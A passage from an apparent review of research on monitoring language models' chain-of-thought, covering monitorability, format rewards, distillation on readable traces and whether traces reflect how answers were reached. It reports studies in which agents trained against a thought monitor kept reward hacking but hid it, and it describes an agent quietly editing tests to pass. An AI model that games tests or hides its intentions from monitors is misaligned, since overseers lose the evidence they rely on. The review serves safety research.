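The finding makes low compliance less reassuring for oversight. A model could begin with "Okay" and still omit a fact or add a misleading reason, so failing a test at the first word is weak evidence about whether it could do either. But the experiment didn't ask models to deceive anyone, so it doesn't show that they can.

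Van Deventer and colleagues also compared control with monitorability across the 12 models. On physics questions, a monitor tried to identify the theorems a model had used by reading its thinking. The monitor tended to do better with models that were better at adding markers or changing style (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74) and worse with models that were better at avoiding a word (−0.55). On other tests the pattern was weak or different. The physics scores all lay between 0.87 and 0.96, so small errors could change the ranking, and 12 models are too few to settle the question.

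The paper scored compliance separately from correctness and reports no effect on accuracy. Qi and colleagues measured losses after supplying an opening sentence, so a model that follows a rule about its thinking may solve fewer problems as a result.

### The monitorability tax

If instructions are unreliable, a developer could have a monitor read the thinking during training and penalize signs of misbehavior. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tried this on agents that cheated to earn their reward. A small amount of this training made the agents more capable and reduced their cheating. After too much of it, they still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed it in their thinking.

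Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll make the test always pass" and then does it. If training penalizes that sentence, the agent can avoid the penalty by fixing the code or by editing the test without saying so. If the second is easier, training can favor it, and the developer loses the evidence that would have exposed the problem.

Because developers may not be able to tell when this has happened, OpenAI's researchers argue that it may be necessary to accept a "monitorability tax". The developer avoids training strongly against the model's thinking so that it stays informative, and accepts a less capable or less well-behaved model as a result. Unlike the legibility tax, this one comes from holding back on training.

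DeepSeek's language reward also acts directly on the thinking, but it depends on the model's choice of words, not its intentions. A model can earn the full reward while describing, in English, a plan to cheat. It therefore has less reason to hide such a plan than if the reward penalized bad intentions, although no one appears to have tested how far this kind of reward can go before it also changes the content of the thinking.

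### Monitorability gains during ordinary training

A model's thinking can also become easier to monitor even when training doesn't reward that. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science or instruction following. The rewards depended only on whether the model did the task correctly and used the right format.

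Most of their tests put a hint about the answer into a question. A monitor, usually Qwen2.5 32B, then read the thinking and judged whether the hint had influenced the model. They used a score from Guan and colleagues:

$$g^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores zero because its specificity is zero, even though its sensitivity is 100%.

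The table shows how much the score rose in the first 300 training steps and how much it changed between steps 300 and 800, averaged over both models and several sets of questions.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further change |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
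| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because Xiong and colleagues took the best score within the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make the best of several scores higher than the starting one. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative, though they could also be partly chance. Training Qwen3 4B on science data even made its thinking harder to monitor on code questions and in tests of whether it was deliberately underperforming.

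Adding instruction-following data at the end of training also helped. Qwen3 4B's best score was 0.542 after training on the other three kinds of data and 0.639 when a further stage used only instruction-following data. The smaller model's scores were 0.420 and 0.566. But the two-stage version trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the extra training may account for some of the difference.

The relationship between capability and monitorability varied by model and task. For the smaller model, better task performance went with easier monitoring on mathematics but often with harder monitoring on other tasks. For Qwen3 4B, better performance went with harder monitoring on mathematics and easier monitoring on code. Capability generally rose, but the main exception was training only on instructions, which gave the largest early gain in monitorability.

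Xiong and colleagues link the gains to less varied outputs and to the models attending more to the prompt while thinking and answering. The answers did not seem to depend more on the thinking. A monitor might therefore score better because the thinking mentions the hint more often, even if the thinking is no more faithful.

The first of these changes fits Sullivan and Koller's results. Their Qwen model mainly became more consistent at something it could already do, and its traces did not get harder to follow. Xiong and colleagues also started with models that had already learned to reason at length, so their early gains may also come from greater consistency. They found almost no gain from training on very hard problems, and found that allowing longer thinking during training could reduce the gain even when it made the model more accurate. The models in both studies are small, so it is uncertain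 whether larger ones would follow the same pattern when trained on problems new to them.

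## Training and distillation on readable traces

If a model loses accuracy in a set format because it has had little practice with it, training should reduce the loss. Lee and colleagues describe the format tax as a gap that open models have yet to close, since most recent closed models show little or none. However, GPT-5.4 nano collapsed under an XML mask, which suggests that skill in one format may not carry over to another. Developers can reward a format directly or train a model on examples that use it. Both methods can make a trace more orderly, but neither guarantees that the trace shows how the model reached its answer.

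### Rewards for valid JSON

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 4B to write recipes as JSON. Each output earned points for five things:

| Reward | What earns it | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Every required field name appears | 1.0 |
| Validity | The output parses as JSON | 1.0 |
| Content | The words overlap with a reference answer | 0.5 |
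| Format | The output is in a code block labelled as JSON | 0.4 |
| Length | No points, but a small penalty if too short or too long | 0 |

Hu and Wu weighted the scoring so that the model would learn the format before the content. An object with all the right fields but entirely wrong contents could score 2.4 of the 2.9 available points, while a perfect recipe in prose, without the field names, could score at most 0.5. Validity rose in the first 100 of 250 training steps, and the content improved afterwards.

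The result was compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples and with a mask. The content score combines word overlap with a rating by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Valid JSON (%) | Correct structure (%) | Content score (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | 72.1 | 65.4 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| Mask | 100.0 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 15.2 |
| Layered reward | 92.1 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 90.6 |

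The reward taught the model most of the format without slowing it down. The mask was still more reliable. Its sixfold slowdown is probably specific to this setup, since Verma found that an ordinary JSON mask slowed generation by a factor of at most 1.27. Hu and Wu acknowledge that their model may need retraining for a new schema, whereas a mask adapts immediately.

These experiments don't measure the format tax, because writing a recipe takes little reasoning and there was no free-form baseline. The paper also tests the method on GSM8K problems in JSON. Training raised the share of valid outputs from 35.2% to 88.9%, but Hu and Wu don't report how many answers were right. On recipes, most of the remaining failures were valid objects with wrong values.

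### Format rewards while a model learns to reason

A format reward can harm performance when the model is also learning to solve problems. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent to answer questions over many turns, using tags to mark its notes, searches and answers. In one version, the agent lost a point and its turn ended if it left out a tag. That version learned faster but finished with an exact-match score of 0.466, compared with 0.709 for an agent rewarded only for its answers. It also wrote less, averaging a peak of 515 tokens instead of 640. According to the paper, the agent learned the tags before it had explored good ways of reasoning, and then had little reason to explore.

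*FrameThinker* (2025) found a similar problem with a model that answers questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. Suppose a correct format and a correct answer are worth one point each. A model that guesses immediately always gets the format right and is correct 25% of the time, for an average of 1.25 points. A request for frames is malformed 40% of the time and earns nothing, but otherwise leads to a correct answer half the time, for an average of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 points, so guessing scores higher. If only correct answers earned points, requesting frames would average 0.30 points and guessing 0.25. The real model learned to stop requesting frames, so the researchers dropped the format reward and relied on the existing penalty for a malformed request, which was that it ended the attempt.

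The effect of a format rule seems to depend on how strict it is and how capable the model is at the start. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that many base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) can't keep to a format at first, so a strict penalty punishes them even when their solutions are correct. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), adding simple rewards to the accuracy reward often worked best, while a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer, meant to stop the model from rambling, could make training collapse early. R1-Zero improved greatly even though, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, its format reward had the same weight as its accuracy reward, but that format didn't restrict the content of the thinking.

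### Training on structured reasoning

The most direct test of whether training removes the format tax would be to convert a model's correct free-form solutions to JSON, train the model on the converted versions and compare it with its free-form baseline. No clear example of this experiment has turned up. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has suitable materials, since it poses questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU in JSON with a thought field before the answer. However, its MATH-500 schema accepts only a number, which would rule out an exact answer such as √2.

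A related experiment used distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, Thaker and Bresler (2025) had the teacher, GPT-4o, translate questions into SQL, the language of most databases. For one student the teacher reasoned in free text, and for another it wrote a query plan, a numbered list of the steps a database would take. Each student was a copy of Qwen3 4B and learned from 1,000 examples the teacher had solved. The table shows the share of test queries that returned the right result.

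| Student's training | Reasoning requested in the test | Correct (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Query plan | 17.0 | 1,465 |
| Free text | Free text | 36.9 | 99 |
| Free text | Query plan | 29.2 | 145 |
| Query plan | Query plan | 45.0 | 362 |

The third row resembles a format tax. A student that had learned to reason in free text lost 7.7 points when the prompt asked for a plan, even with worked examples. The student trained on plans avoided this loss and scored 8.1 points higher than the free-text student did in free text. Mistral 7B, an older model, gained 4.2 points from training on plans instead of free text.

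The gain may come from length rather than structure, because the plans were 3.6 times as long as the free-text reasoning and no student was trained on free text of that length. Training on free text also gave slightly better results on the hardest questions (27.5% against 25.5%) and on queries that had to join several tables.

Thaker and Bresler scored only the queries, so it is unclear how well the plans would serve a reader. In their sample plan for finding the most popular movie, the database reads the table row by row and skips any movie without the highest popularity. Nobody could carry out this plan as written, because no step finds out what the highest popularity is.

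Part of the measured gain from distillation can also come from the student learning the required answer format. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student had to put its answer to each olympiad problem inside a pair of tags. Before distillation, it left out the tags on 19% of problems and scored 40%, but it scored 46% with a parser that also accepted other clearly marked answers. After distillation, the two parsers gave almost identical results. About 15% of the apparent improvement came from learning to use the tags, which took only the first 100 training steps.

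### Which traces teach a student best

A developer who wants a readable model might train it on readable traces. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests how this training affects accuracy on questions about overlapping periods in a person's life. One question lists ten facts about Morus Hasratyan and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

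They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of trace. The first was DeepSeek-R1's own thinking on questions it had answered correctly. For the second and third, GPT-4o mini turned that thinking into a summary of under 100 words and, separately, into an explanation. A program produced the fourth kind, which they call correct traces, by filling in a template. For the question above, the correct trace would give the relation as "during" and quote the fact about the museum.

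R1's thinking produced the most accurate student in three of the four cases, all except Qwen3 8B. The correct traces produced less accurate students than the summaries or the explanations did.

Readers had the opposite preference. Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people and showed each of them five examples of one kind of trace. These are some of the ratings, from 1 to 5:

| Trace | Could follow each step | Understood why the model concluded this | Saw no major gaps | Mental demand |
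|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's thinking | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.53 | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| Correct trace | 4.84 | 4.86 | 4.72 | 2.31 |

(The paper labels these scores as medians, but whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.82, another score it reports, so they are probably averages.)

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on whatever works best and write separate explanations for users. Training on the most readable of these four traces did work poorly, but the results don't show that readability was the reason.

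Length is an obvious alternative explanation. The correct traces averaged about 45 tokens, while R1's thinking often ran to several hundred words. R1 also used the extra words for useful work, going through the jobs one at a time and comparing their dates with the period in question. The correct trace states the relation and the relevant fact but never compares any dates, so a student trained on it has to do the comparison without writing anything down. Sarwar and colleagues raised accuracy with outcome blocks, which added short conclusions to the rough work instead of replacing it.

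The explanations are a better comparison, because they did describe the dates and were still easier to read than R1's thinking. Three of the four students did worse when trained on the explanations than on R1's thinking. But the explanations were also shorter, and a different model wrote them after the answer was known. A cleaner experiment would compare a messy trace with a clear one of the same length with the same steps.

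The choice of task matters as well. In a companion paper, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students on correct traces, on deliberately wrong ones, and on answers with no trace. The wrong traces named the wrong relation and quoted irrelevant facts but ended with the right answer. CoTemp is the set of questions about overlapping periods, MARCO consists of real search queries, and bAbI tests simple deductions. Accuracy is in percent:

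| Task | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

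The readability study used only CoTemp, where the template lowered accuracy even compared with no trace. One reason may be that the template makes the student first choose between four relations, and Qwen3 1.7B chose the right one only 47% of the time. On MARCO, correct traces were the best of the three for both students. Correct traces therefore scored low in the readability study partly because the template suited the task badly.

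The wrong traces are more troubling for a reader. The smaller CoTemp students learned to write irrelevant facts and then give the right answer, and they were slightly more accurate than students trained without traces. A model can evidently learn to write traces that have little to do with its answers.

The ratings measured how clear the traces seemed, and readers didn't have to find mistakes. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean that a trace has no gaps and fits the facts in the question, not that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Readers gave the correct traces 4.72 for having no major gaps, although those traces left out the comparison of dates.

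### Right answers with invalid steps

Whether a trace is a sound derivation is usually hard to check automatically, because ordinary language is too loose for a program to verify. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this problem with iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems for which the generator records exactly which quantities depend on which others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. In condensed form, the correct trace is:

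```
w = ilea per manatee             = 18
A = manatees per marsh           = 3 + w = 21
Q = salivary glands per manatee  = A     = 21
m = organs per manatee           = Q + w = 39  -> 16
z = organs per marsh             = A * m = 336 -> 14
```

A program parses the trace and applies four checks. The trace must define every letter before using it, each step must use exactly the quantities the problem calls for, the arithmetic must be right, and the last step must define the quantity in the question. If the fourth line were m = A + w, the result would still be 16, because A and Q are both 21. But the line would add manatees to ilea, so the trace would fail the second check.

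Puduppully and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. One model learned from valid traces and another from answers alone. They then tested both on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length:

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained on valid traces (%) | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Accuracy, trained without traces (%) | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
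| Right answers with an invalid trace (%) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 31.6 |

Valid traces clearly helped the model with harder problems. Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model without traces had learned almost nothing about the longest ones. But as the problems got longer than those in training, a right answer became weaker evidence of a sound derivation, even though all the training traces were valid and the model had no incentive to hide anything.

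Of the 750 invalid traces behind right answers at 23 operations, 352 did not parse, though a person might still have followed some of them. None contained an arithmetic error. Another 384 passed every check on the trace alone but failed when the program compared them with the problem. Most of these used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, as in the manatee example, or produced a wrong value that a later step multiplied by zero. With only 23 possible values, such coincidences are much more common than in ordinary arithmetic, so the 31.6% could be lower on other problems. These are still the errors a reader would be most likely to miss, because every line looks reasonable and the sums are right.

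Validity also remained a good guide to whether the answer was correct. On problems with 23 operations, the model was right 94% of the time when its trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was invalid. Some valid traces still led to wrong answers because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not whether the step should add or multiply them.

In another test, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first tenth of each training trace. The model trained on these traces learned to write scrambled openings, so none of its traces was valid. Its accuracy at 23 operations was 60.1%, about the same as with clean traces. Accuracy fell to 27.8% when the first 30% of sentences were scrambled. A model can evidently make some use of text that people can't read, but this one needed most of the derivation intact.

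Another model, trained on valid traces from unrelated problems, solved 82% of problems of the lengths used in training, though every trace it wrote belonged to some other problem. The model trained without traces solved 88%, which weakens the evidence that irrelevant traces are useful.

A concise trace can also mislead readers about how much a model plans. The model trained on valid traces almost never calculated anything the question didn't need, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. In training, though, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues kept 20-operation problems the same but asked for a different quantity, 3.7% of the correct solutions included unnecessary steps, up from 0.4%. Nearly all of those steps led toward the quantity the original question asked for. The rate is still low, but the increase suggests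 the brevity came partly from how the training questions were written.

These models are tiny and the problems artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reasoning models. But the experiment had an exact check, which nearly all the traces that people read in practice lack.

### Which steps changed the answer

Even when every step in a trace is sound, a reader may want to know which of them led the model to its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step by how much it changes the model's chance of success. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, then

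$$A(s,a) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid s, a) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid s).$$

"Success" can mean reaching the correct answer, but in most of the analysis it means reaching the same final answer as the original trace, so a step toward a wrong answer can also count as important.

To estimate these chances, they cut the trace before and after a step and let the model continue 50 times from each point. If 26 continuations reach the original answer without the step and 47 reach it with the step, the chance rises from 52% to 94%, and the importance is 0.42. These percentages match one of their geometry examples, where the model wrote that it might have placed a point wrongly. Earlier in the same trace, it had written in almost the same words that it might have set up the problem wrongly, but that step did not change the chance of reaching the original answer.

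With only 50 continuations, random variation can easily move an estimate by several points. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting jumps over the whole trace and counted a step as consequential only if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the chance by more than 10 points. About 2% of steps qualified in the traces of Qwen3 1.7B with thinking off.

They then asked four Qwen models to judge the importance of each step from the text. The larger judges did better than chance, but even the best one's ranking score was about a ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the estimates. Training the judges for the task helped mainly with wrong solutions. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. In solutions with right answers, 8% to 16% were, when about 72% was possible.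 Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the model often seemed to invent its answer at the end, which makes the consequential step easier to find.

People may not do much better. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked readers which step in a trace had influenced a later one. Readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority's choice was still right only 42% of the time. This task differs from judging a step's effect on the final answer, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

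A step can be logically necessary and still have little importance in this sense. In the calendar task, the model must add 45 minutes to 14:00 to get the start of Leo's meeting right. But if it would do that addition in nearly every attempt, writing it down barely changes the chance of success, so the step's importance is close to zero. Importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which isn't in the trace. A reader can therefore miss the important steps and still check whether the solution is right, as the small monitor in Roytburg and colleagues' study often could on mathematics.

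Du and colleagues also found that with thinking turned on, 61% of responses had a high chance of a correct answer from the first step onward, up from 24% without it. They conclude that the model had effectively solved those problems before it started to respond. But the same point applies here. Each estimate lets the model write the rest of its reasoning, so a high chance at the start may only mean that the model reliably works out the answer later.

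The measure is more revealing when the prompt already settles the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3 1.7B, with thinking on, 100 anecdotes and asked whether each one's author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added a hint in the author's favor, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses had a consequential step. In the other 85%, the model appears to weigh up the case, but no single step had much effect on the verdict.
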